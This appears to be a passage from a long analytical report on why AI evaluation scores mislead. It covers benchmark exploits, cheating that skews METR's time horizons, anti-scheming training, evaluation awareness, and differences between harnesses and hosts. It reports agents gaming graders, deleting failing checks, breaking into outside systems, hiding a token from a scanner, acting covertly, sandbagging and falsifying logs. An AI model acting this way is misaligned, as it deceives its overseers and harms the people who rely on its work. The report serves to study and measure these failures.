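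In April 2026 the team described an audit of eight benchmarks. R&D World reports that the exploits scored 100% on five of them and about 100% on a sixth, without solving any tasks. The paper followed in May and covered ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer. BenchJack found working exploits for all ten and reached near-perfect scores on nine, again without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task, but the exploit still passed every task in one part of it.

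Wang and colleagues counted 219 distinct flaws. Most affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and the second type explains the near-perfect scores. In many cases, writing better questions would not help, because the benchmark did not separate the agent from the scoring software or because that software relied on results the agent could have altered.

The team then had another coding agent repair each benchmark. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. According to Wang and colleagues, the benchmarks that stayed vulnerable had flaws in their basic design that small repairs could not fix, such as running the agent and the scoring program together.

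For the four benchmarks that responded well, the team repeated the cycle of attack and repair up to three times. The share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to below 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a test of web browsing, meaning that BenchJack found no further exploits there. The same coding tool, Claude Code, ran both the attacks and the repairs, so a different attacker might find exploits that it missed. The repairs were the researchers' own experiments, and the public versions of the benchmarks may not include them.

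Published scores may still be accurate on a benchmark where a program that solves nothing can get a perfect score. In the release example, a test's usefulness for making decisions depended on how often bad systems pass, which here depends on how often real agents exploit such loopholes. CAISI found that agents seldom did so successfully, but Cursor found that one newer model looked up answers in most of its runs. The audit shows that nine of these benchmarks offer little protection against a model that tries to exploit them, so a high score on them is hard to interpret unless someone has checked the transcripts.

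### Three time horizons for one model

Evaluators who check the transcripts must still decide how to score runs in which the agent cheated. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) had corrected the misreading that the time horizon is how long the model can work on its own.

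To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. It calculated the horizon in three ways:

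| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different results. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 8 hours and ten at tasks that take 32 hours. On the 8-hour tasks, it succeeds properly six times, fails twice and cheats twice. On the 32-hour tasks, it succeeds properly once, fails twice and cheats seven times.

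If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 60% to 10% between the two lengths. A straight line on a logarithmic scale of task length crosses 50% at about 10.6 hours, which is the horizon. Discarding the cheating runs gives rates of 75% and 33%, and a horizon of about 18 hours. But the second rate comes from only three runs. If one more of them had succeeded, it would be 67%, and the line would not cross 50% between the two lengths. If cheating counts as success, both rates are 80%, so the horizon is beyond the longest task.

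When cheating counts as failure, the result measures the length of the tasks that a model completes within the rules, under the given instructions, so it reflects both conduct and ability. It understates ability if the model could have solved some of the tasks without cheating, as Opus 4.8 evidently could on SWE-bench Pro. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this scoring method puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February.

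If the runs in which a model cheated are discarded, the score shows only how well the model does when it does not cheat. That equals its general ability only if cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs overstate its ability because they leave out its hardest cases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

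If cheating counts as success, the figure measures how long a task can be before the model can no longer pass it, even by cheating. The figure has some meaning because finding a bug in a test environment takes skill, but it is weak evidence of the model's ability to do the software work that the tasks were meant to measure.

If METR had detected all the cheating, the first and last figures, 11.3 and more than 270 hours, would be lower and upper limits on what the model could do without cheating, because each cheating run would otherwise have either succeeded or failed. Those limits are too far apart to be much use, and the upper one is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Detection is also imperfect, and any cheating METR missed counts as success under all three rules. METR adds that how often a model cheats can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. It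 therefore did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

METR still assessed the risk, concluding that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but benchmark scores can have the same problem, and a trend is weak evidence about a model that departs from it.

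METR has since added tasks that would take people much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks extend the range METR can measure but leave open how to count a run in which the model cheated. To settle that, evaluators would have to close the loopholes that allowed the cheating and run the tasks again, as Cursor did.

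### A flaw in the test or a fact about the system

A cheating run shows that the test had a loophole and that the model used it. Evaluators can fix the loophole, but whether the cheating also matters in deployment depends on whether users' tasks have a similar one.

For the software company choosing a coding agent, letting the agent look up published fixes is mostly a flaw in the test. Nobody has published fixes for the bugs in the company's private code, so the agent will have to solve them itself and will do worse than it did on the test. But if a bug is in an open-source library and someone has already fixed it, a good engineer would copy the fix, and the company might even prefer an agent that looks for one.

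Grader gaming is more likely to carry over to deployment, because the company also uses automated tests to decide which changes to accept. An agent that removes a failing check to pass a benchmark can do the same in the company's repository, leaving the bug in the merged code.

The damage from gamed passes can outweigh the gain from a higher score. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 of the company's tasks, and the company merges every change that passes its tests. Agent A passes 80, six of them by weakening a check, while agent B passes 70, all with sound fixes. Give a sound fix a value of 1, a change that fails the tests 0, and a merged change that only appears to work −5. Agent A's total is then 74 − 30 = 44, and agent B's is 70. Counting the six gamed passes as failures would give scores of 74 and 70, which still puts the worse agent first because it ignores the harm done by merging those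 changes. The company therefore needs to know the rate of gaming as well as the corrected score.

There is good evidence that this rate depends partly on the model. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model examined sometimes attempted to cheat in AISI's hacking tests. AISI used an AI monitor to search the test transcripts. The rates and methods differed between models, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports a wider spread on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok.

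Such rates still depend on the test conditions. CAISI found that some of its instructions had been unclear or too broad. For example, it had not told agents not to look up Cybench answers, and it had forbidden research on CVE-Bench that it considered reasonable. A model that crashes a server may have misunderstood the task if nobody said how to attack it, but crashing the server after an explicit prohibition is more worrying. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in ordinary use.

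A model that tries to gain score without doing the task can do harm before anyone deploys it. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task so that it was impossible, and the model under test ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

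Asking the model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and less than half the time they described what they had done as wrong. Reading the model's written reasoning is not enough either, because models often cheated without mentioning it there.

A more direct check is to set impossible tasks, which an agent can pass only by cheating. CAISI cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases. The company could do the same by taking a few of its own bug reports, adding tests that contradict the request, and counting how often each agent reports the contradiction instead of finding a way to pass.

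## Safety tests that models are trained on or recognise

A developer that finds its agent faking passes on impossible tasks will usually try to train it to stop, then run the tasks again. Much of safety evaluation works this way. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of its capabilities. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of such evaluations. If the developer has trained the model on the failures those evaluations measure, the better score may reflect safer behaviour or only familiarity with the test.

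### The repair loop

Developers who repair a safety failure typically go through these steps:

1. Someone finds the failure, in testing or in use.
2. The developer builds an evaluation from it, with situations in which a model could fail in the same way and a rule for scoring what the model does.
3. The developer changes the training to make the failure rarer.
4. It runs the evaluation again, and keeps it to check later models for the same fault.

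OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods got round restrictions on its access in ways the existing evaluations had not covered. OpenAI suspended access to the model and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to retain them. Before restoring limited access, it added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI says that improvement on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in production.

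Every repair depends on a claim of that kind, but OpenAI published no failure rates from before and after, and it introduced the monitor along with the new training. It replayed some of the earlier incidents, mainly to test whether the new safeguards caught bad actions rather than whether the model attempted fewer. OpenAI also saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but how much this shows depends on how many sessions gave the model an opportunity. If the model broke out in an average of one in 1,000 such sessions, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no incidents in 500.

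Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* for pausing and for publishing the report, but he doubts that repairs of this kind will be enough in the long run. He thinks developers can safely learn from failures if they use them to find the underlying problem, but not if they patch one symptom after another. OpenAI's training on remembering instructions does address a cause, but it would not obviously help with another incident, in which the model split an access token into pieces to get it past a scanner and stated this purpose in its reasoning.

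The loop also fixes only the failures that someone catches. Suppose an agent takes 100 bad actions a week, 80 of them crude and 20 well hidden, and monitors catch 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the hidden ones. The developer sees 74 bad actions. If training then eliminates only the crude ones, the number the developer sees falls by 97%, to two, while the true number falls by 80%, to 20. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that turning caught failures into evaluations and training on them may keep favouring models that misbehave only where they expect no monitoring.

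### What a better second score can mean

Suppose an agent ignores explicit restrictions 20% of the time, both in an evaluation and in use. After training, it ignores them in only 2% of the evaluation's cases. The training may have removed the cause of the failure, taught the model how to respond in those particular cases, or left it inclined to behave differently whenever it recognises a test. Each explanation predicts different failure rates elsewhere:

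| What explains the improvement | Original cases | New cases, built independently | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training removed the cause | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| The model learned the tested cases | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| The model behaves differently when it recognises a test | 2% | 2% | 20% |

New cases can show whether the model merely learned the old ones, but only if they differ enough. If the same team writes them with the same file layout and style of warning, the model may treat them as more of what it trained on. The model may also recognise very different cases as tests, and to rule that out the developer needs evidence from actual use or from a test that the model cannot tell from actual use. MacDermott's argument about training against a detector gives reason to expect that some of the improvement will not carry over.

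A model's score can also improve by chance on a second run. Suppose a model fails each of 100 situations half the time, and the developer runs each situation once and builds an evaluation from the roughly 50 that the model fails. The failure rate on those cases starts at 100% because of how they were selected. On a second run it will be about 50%, even without any training in between. The developer can correct for this by rerunning the original model alongside the trained one.

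### Training models not to act covertly

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published an experiment on scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. Training against scheming may eliminate it or teach the model to conceal it better, and according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the two outcomes look the same from outside. The researchers measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

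Researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models with a method called deliberative alignment. They taught the models to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting, rather than only rewarding good behaviour. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and to refuse and alert someone if it cannot comply. This training might help a model apply the principles in unfamiliar situations, while punishing particular acts might only teach it to avoid getting caught.

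To test this, the researchers used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. The people who built these had not built the training environments, and they used different methods and had different uses of the models in mind. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, although some rare, serious failures remained.

This is good evidence that the models had not just learned the training cases. If they had, their rates on such different tests should have stayed about the same. But training and testing were not fully separate, because OpenAI and Apollo shared both sets of environments. The result therefore relies on the two sets having been built independently, not on their having been kept secret.

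The improvement was much smaller on conversations chosen to represent real use of ChatGPT. Deception in these conversations, such as falsely claiming to have improved a user's code, fell by about half, from 31.4% to 14.2%, whereas covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold. The two reductions aren't directly comparable because they were measured using different methods. OpenAI could not fully explain why the improvement was smaller, but suggested that the models' awareness of being tested might be one reason.

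The anti-scheming training made models more likely to mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), one of the Apollo researchers, says the rate of such remarks at least doubled. The increase occurred even though the researchers had removed transcripts containing these remarks at an early stage of training. Covert actions became more common when the researchers deleted the remarks from the models' reasoning and rarer when they inserted similar ones.

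The test recognition that o3 puts in writing probably cannot account for the whole fall in its rate of covert action, from 13% to 0.4%. If o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test, and otherwise did so as often as before the training, the share of runs in which it failed to recognise the test would have to shrink by a factor of about 32. It would then have to recognise at least 97% of the tests after training, and a doubling of awareness would achieve that only if it had already recognised about half of them. However, the written remarks may be an incomplete record. When a fifth of the transcripts mention a test, as Hobbhahn says, researchers have to ask whether the model also recognised the test in some of the others and did not write it down.

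The training probably reduced covert behaviour in general, but a thirtyfold reduction is unlikely once the models are deployed. OpenAI itself warns that the models' rising awareness of being tested may confound the result.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not this changes its behaviour. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same when it believes it is being tested and when it does not. A model can be highly aware and fully invariant, in which case its awareness does not make the test less valid.

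Researchers can measure whether models recognise tests separately from how they behave. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use and asked them to tell the two apart. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On transcripts of agents using tools, it scored 0.95 and human reviewers scored 0.996. All the models answered "test" too often.

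More recently, a model identified standard safety tests 98.9 to 100% of the time when researchers asked, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. This may be only weak support for the 97% in the scheming example, because the question itself can make a model suspicious, as it did for some of the models in Needham and colleagues' study. If o3 could also have identified most of the tests before its anti-scheming training, recognition did not stop it from acting covertly in 13% of them.

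An earlier stage of training provides a clearer example of a model recognising tests more often without behaving better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of the reinforcement learning OpenAI used to make o3. This training rewarded success at capability tasks and came before any safety training. As it progressed, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one test, the model privately answers a survey about upgrades, then must give a safety board a copy, which it can falsify. The model reasoned increasingly about oversight and rewards in this test, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it started.

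Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The term is broader than evaluation awareness, and it applies even when the reasoning is wrong. For example, a model may correctly work out that it is in an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following instructions, when the intended behaviour is to refuse dangerous ones.

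In a test of whether a model would falsify safety logs, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of an earlier stage of reinforcement learning and the released o3. Metagaming, or reasoning about the grader, fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to leave its reasoning about the grader unwritten. Later training had not suppressed such reasoning everywhere, since in a test of deliberate underperformance metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

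Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more often. This suggests that the model had misbehaved less because it recognised the tests, though Hobbhahn notes that questions about causation remain, and suppressing a feature may change more than one belief.

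Anthropic now reports how often a model's recognition of a test affects its behaviour. A judge model scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10, using evidence from the audited model's internal workings, and a score of 6 or more means that recognising the test influenced a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic reports almost nothing about how the choices changed. A model that double-checked its permissions because it suspected a test would count the same as one that hid a mistake for the same reason. Readers cannot use the 43% to correct a safety score without knowing the direction and size of the effect.

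A model would look safer by scoring higher on a test of conduct, but by scoring lower on a test of dangerous abilities. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's concern that a model might "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, on a test of dangerous abilities.

More realistic tests help, but what seems realistic depends on the model. Apollo once built a test around a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini, but the model being tested rejected the idea that an o4 or o5 could exist and insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5. The researchers rewrote the scenario until the model found it plausible. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, says that newer models may easily recognise that an environment is a test even if it seemed real to the previous generation. A developer that repeats an old evaluation on each new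 model may therefore be comparing models that differ in how often they recognise it as a test.

### Six models in tests and in use

Measuring how much test results differ from behaviour in use requires observing both. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this at OpenAI for six models. They studied what agents do when they encounter a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task.

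Researchers compared a safety evaluation on respecting warnings with real sessions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in which the agent faced a comparable decision. OpenAI had removed identifying details from the sessions. For each model, the gap is the difference between its success rates in the evaluation and in the real sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the main figures and reports that the researchers consider the matching approximate.

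| Measure | In the evaluation | In production |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all six models | Lower by 10.2 to 37.4 points | Higher |
| Runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test | 57.0% to 83.7% | 4.6% to 23.5% |

All six models respected warnings less often in the evaluation, where they were far more likely to say they were in a test. If recognising a test made models more careful, they should have respected warnings more often there.

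Hsu and Arnesen then looked at what the models thought the evaluation was for. Overall, the models succeeded in 46.1% of attempts. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when their reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was to resist prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads. An agent that mistakes a genuine warning for planted text will try to pass the imagined test by ignoring the warning. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps.

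These comparisons do not show whether the guess caused the behaviour. Some warnings may have been badly worded, which could have made them both look like attacks and easy to ignore. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly affect its success. Telling it the evaluation's correct purpose raised success substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered success substantially.

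This experiment is the best evidence in the study that beliefs about a test's purpose can change behaviour. Announcing an evaluation had no effect, but this is weaker evidence because the models mentioned a test in more than half of their attempts without any announcement, and telling a model something it has already worked out may well change nothing. Naming the correct purpose also gives the model a strong hint about what to do, so the higher success rate does not show how it behaves in use.

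The experiment also does not show that wrong guesses caused the whole gap. If every attempt had succeeded as often as those with a correct guess, the overall rate would have risen by 15.2 points, less than half of the largest gap. A model that guessed wrong unusually often could gain more. The evaluation may also have been harder than the real cases, because evaluators write such situations to provoke a failure, whereas many warnings in ordinary coding work are easy to heed. With only six models and approximate matching, the study cannot determine how much each factor contributed.

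### Why being watched can make behaviour worse

Models don't always behave better when they know they are being watched, though many people expect them to. In the anti-scheming experiments, reasoning about a test made covert actions rarer, but Hsu and Arnesen did not find that awareness of a test improved behaviour. The results probably differ because a model's response depends on how it understands the test. The desired behaviour may be easy to guess in a scenario about hiding information from an overseer, while a warning in the middle of a coding task is more ambiguous.

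*Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes an extreme case in which Anthropic researchers damaged a model on purpose. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model behaved no worse than the ordinary one on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. The experiment can't show how common this behaviour is in released models, but it does show that a model can behave worse under visible grading, so a poor test result does not always mean equally poor conduct elsewhere.

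When an agent recognises a test, its score can depend on whether it guesses the test's purpose correctly. Suppose an agent respects warnings 80% of the time when deployed, and also in the 30% of test runs in which it does not recognise the test. In the other 70%, it respects them 95% of the time if it guesses the purpose correctly and 40% of the time if it guesses wrongly. If half of its guesses are right, it scores 71%. If nine in ten are right, it scores 87%. The first score is below its deployed rate and the second is above it, even though the agent recognises the test equally often in both cases.

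In the repair loop, a developer that trains the agent on the evaluation may therefore teach it to guess the purpose correctly, which would raise the score from 71% to 87% without changing its behaviour in use. New cases built by other people would show the same improvement if their purpose was equally easy to guess. To check for this, the developer could group the runs by the purpose the agent states in its reasoning and compare success within each group before and after training. In the example, the success rates within the groups stay at 95%, 40% and 80%, and only the number of runs in each group changes. The check fails if the agent stops writing down its guesses, as o3 may have done in the test with the safety logs.

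### What the scores are still good for

Despite the gaps, OpenAI concluded in December that the evaluation was still informative for comparing models, because models that scored better on it also tended to do better in production. In Koyejo's terms, the order of the models partly carried over to production, but the level of their scores did not.

Comparing models by their evaluation scores is safest when one is far ahead. The largest and smallest gaps between evaluation and use differ by 27.2 points, so a lead smaller than that could disappear or reverse in use. For example, a model that respects 60% of warnings in the evaluation and has a gap of 11 points will respect 71% in use, while one that respects 45% and has a gap of 37 points will respect 82%. OpenAI reports only a tendency across six models, so reversals like this are possible.

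There is even less reason to assume that the order holds between a model and its repaired version. The repair may change the gap, for instance by making the model guess wrongly about the test less often. The repaired model would then rank above the original in the evaluation but behave no better in use. OpenAI has begun to track the gap directly, which would reveal this if there were enough comparable cases from before and after the repair.

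OpenAI acknowledges that production records are also incomplete, because monitors miss some misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done next. It therefore also gives auditor agents a large amount of computing power to search for failures, varying the task after each attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and removing validation checks that blocked their progress. OpenAI turns such findings into new fixed evaluations, which starts the repair loop again. The auditors' search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen.

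The comparison between models may be enough for the software company to decide which agent to try, but the company also needs to know how often that agent will ignore a warning in its repository. If a new model scored 60% on an evaluation like Hsu and Arnesen's, and the gap between its score and its behaviour in use fell within the range they observed, it would respect between 70% and 97% of warnings in use. At 70%, the company would want an engineer to approve every risky action, while at 97% it might let the agent handle the reversible ones alone.

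## The tested configuration and the deployed one

Even without evaluation awareness, a score can fail to predict a system's behaviour simply because it came from a different system. A configuration is the exact combination of model version, harness, settings, safeguards and serving setup, and two configurations with the same model name can differ in everything else. A developer might measure the coding agent's 80% score at the highest reasoning effort, in a harness its own engineers built. The software company might use the same model through a cloud host, at the default effort, inside an editor that adds pages of its own instructions.

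Each difference can leave the deployed system better or worse than its score:

| What differs | The deployed system may do better if | It may do worse if |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | the developer has improved the model since the test | customers cannot get the version that was tested |
| Harness | the product's harness suits the model and the test used a generic one | the developer tuned the harness to the benchmark |
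| Tools | the agent can search documentation that the test withheld | the company forbids internet access that the test allowed |
| Reasoning budget | the customer pays for more reasoning than the evaluator did | the test ran at maximum effort and the product does not |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | it explains the job | its rules conflict with the task |
| Safeguards | they stop harmful actions that the test counted | they refuse or interrupt legitimate work |
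| Provider | the evaluator's requests ran into errors | the customer's host cuts answers short |
| Later updates | they fix faults | they improve one quality at the expense of another |

Developers choose the configuration for the capability scores they publish, so those scores are more likely to be too high for a customer's purposes than too low. Independent evaluators' scores can instead be too low. Epoch AI, for example, gives every model an empty system prompt, while commercial products usually come with long instructions.

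### Changing only the harness or the host

The size of these effects depends on how much the surrounding software has to do. A coding agent's harness determines which tools it has and what instructions it works under, so a poor harness can lower a good model's score. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. The benchmark has about 500 tasks, so chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than 6 points between two runs.

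These choices mattered much less on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions that each need only a single reply. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss model on it with different prompts and settings for the randomness of its output, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

Anyone testing an open-weight model also has to choose a host, because many companies host the same published weights. Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and averaged four runs for each. It retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one of the models, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% through some hosts and below 40% through others.

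Some hosts of GLM-4.6 had low scores on the science questions because they rejected requests over usage limits, and others because they returned empty answers or cut them off early. If a host returns a usable answer to half the questions and the model gets 80% of those right, the score is 40%. An evaluator who wants to measure GLM-4.6 itself should remove these failures, as Epoch AI normally does before publishing a score, but a customer of that host will still encounter them.

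Some faults are harder to notice because the answers look normal. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, did not send the reasoning setting correctly to Amazon's service, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels. The format of the connection can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one.

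### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two very different scores for it on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and is scored on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both on a set of games that ARC Prize has not made public.

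With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra has to decide which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations, so Astra can build on its earlier work. The 62.7% score therefore measures how efficiently Astra learns a new game through a minimal, shared interface, and the 99.9% score measures how efficiently it does so with its developer's memory system.

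The two scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, because reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and hardly any with the adapter. A single figure for the effect of the harness or of more reasoning would be misleading, because the size of each effect depends on the other setting. The adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort, costing about $17,000 to $23,000 a run compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

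OpenAI had already investigated the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol could see recent moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

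OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because it trains its models with them and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. It has an interest in the higher score, but the argument is sound for anyone who plans to use those products. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different developers, and a shared interface prevents each developer from picking whatever settings suit the benchmark. The shared interface is not entirely neutral, though, because a harness that discards reasoning disadvantages a model trained to rely on it compared with one trained to keep good notes.

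Some press reports compared scores from the two harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including The Next Web itself, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison suggests an improvement of 92 points, but the improvement on the Standard harness was 55. The article's title, however, overstates the harness's effect. Similar memory settings raised Sol's score to only 38.3%, admittedly on a different set of games, so the model must also account for a good deal of Astra's near-perfect score.

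### How a small average effect can hide large ones

Games and coding tasks depend heavily on memory and tools. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, studied the effect of the harness on ordinary safety benchmarks, most of which ask multiple-choice questions. He tested six models on 2,617 items from four benchmarks. These covered social bias, common misconceptions, the refusal of harmful and harmless requests, and sycophancy, meaning the tendency to give the opinion that the user seems to want. Each model answered the questions directly and through three harnesses:

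- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools.
- A critic, in which a second copy of the model reviews the answer and the first copy may revise it.
- Map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into parts, answers the parts in separate calls, and then combines the results.

Gringras registered his main hypotheses before collecting the data and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The share of safe answers was 75.9% without a harness, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Harness type explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But on the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8.

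Both findings can be true because the 0.5% describes the average effect of each harness over all models and benchmarks. A fall of 16.8 points and a rise of 18.8 average to a rise of one point. Across the five models with usable sycophancy results, the average change under map-reduce was only 0.4 points. The large changes appear as an interaction, meaning that the effect of a harness depends on the model, and a figure for harness type alone leaves this out.

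The share of variation is also small because it is measured against the variance of individual answers, which is large. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, and with 74% of answers safe, the variance of a single answer is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The variance between the four average rates is about 0.0009. Dividing this by the variance of a single answer gives roughly 0.4%, close to the published 0.5%. So even map-reduce's average loss of 7.3 points, or one extra unsafe answer in every 14, accounts for a tiny share of the variation. Concluding from the 0.5% that the harness hardly matters would therefore be a statistical mistake as well as a mistake about models.

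The loss of 7.3 points may be partly an artefact of the test. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, the calls that answered the parts almost never received the answer options, so they answered it as an open-ended question. The final call did receive the options. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that scores on sycophancy questions rose from 33.7% to 53.3% when the format changed from multiple choice to open-ended, although he also had to score the two formats differently. People who use a deployed assistant seldom supply answer options, so the loss is weak evidence that map-reduce makes a real product less safe, though it is a good reason to distrust multiple-choice scores under map-reduce.

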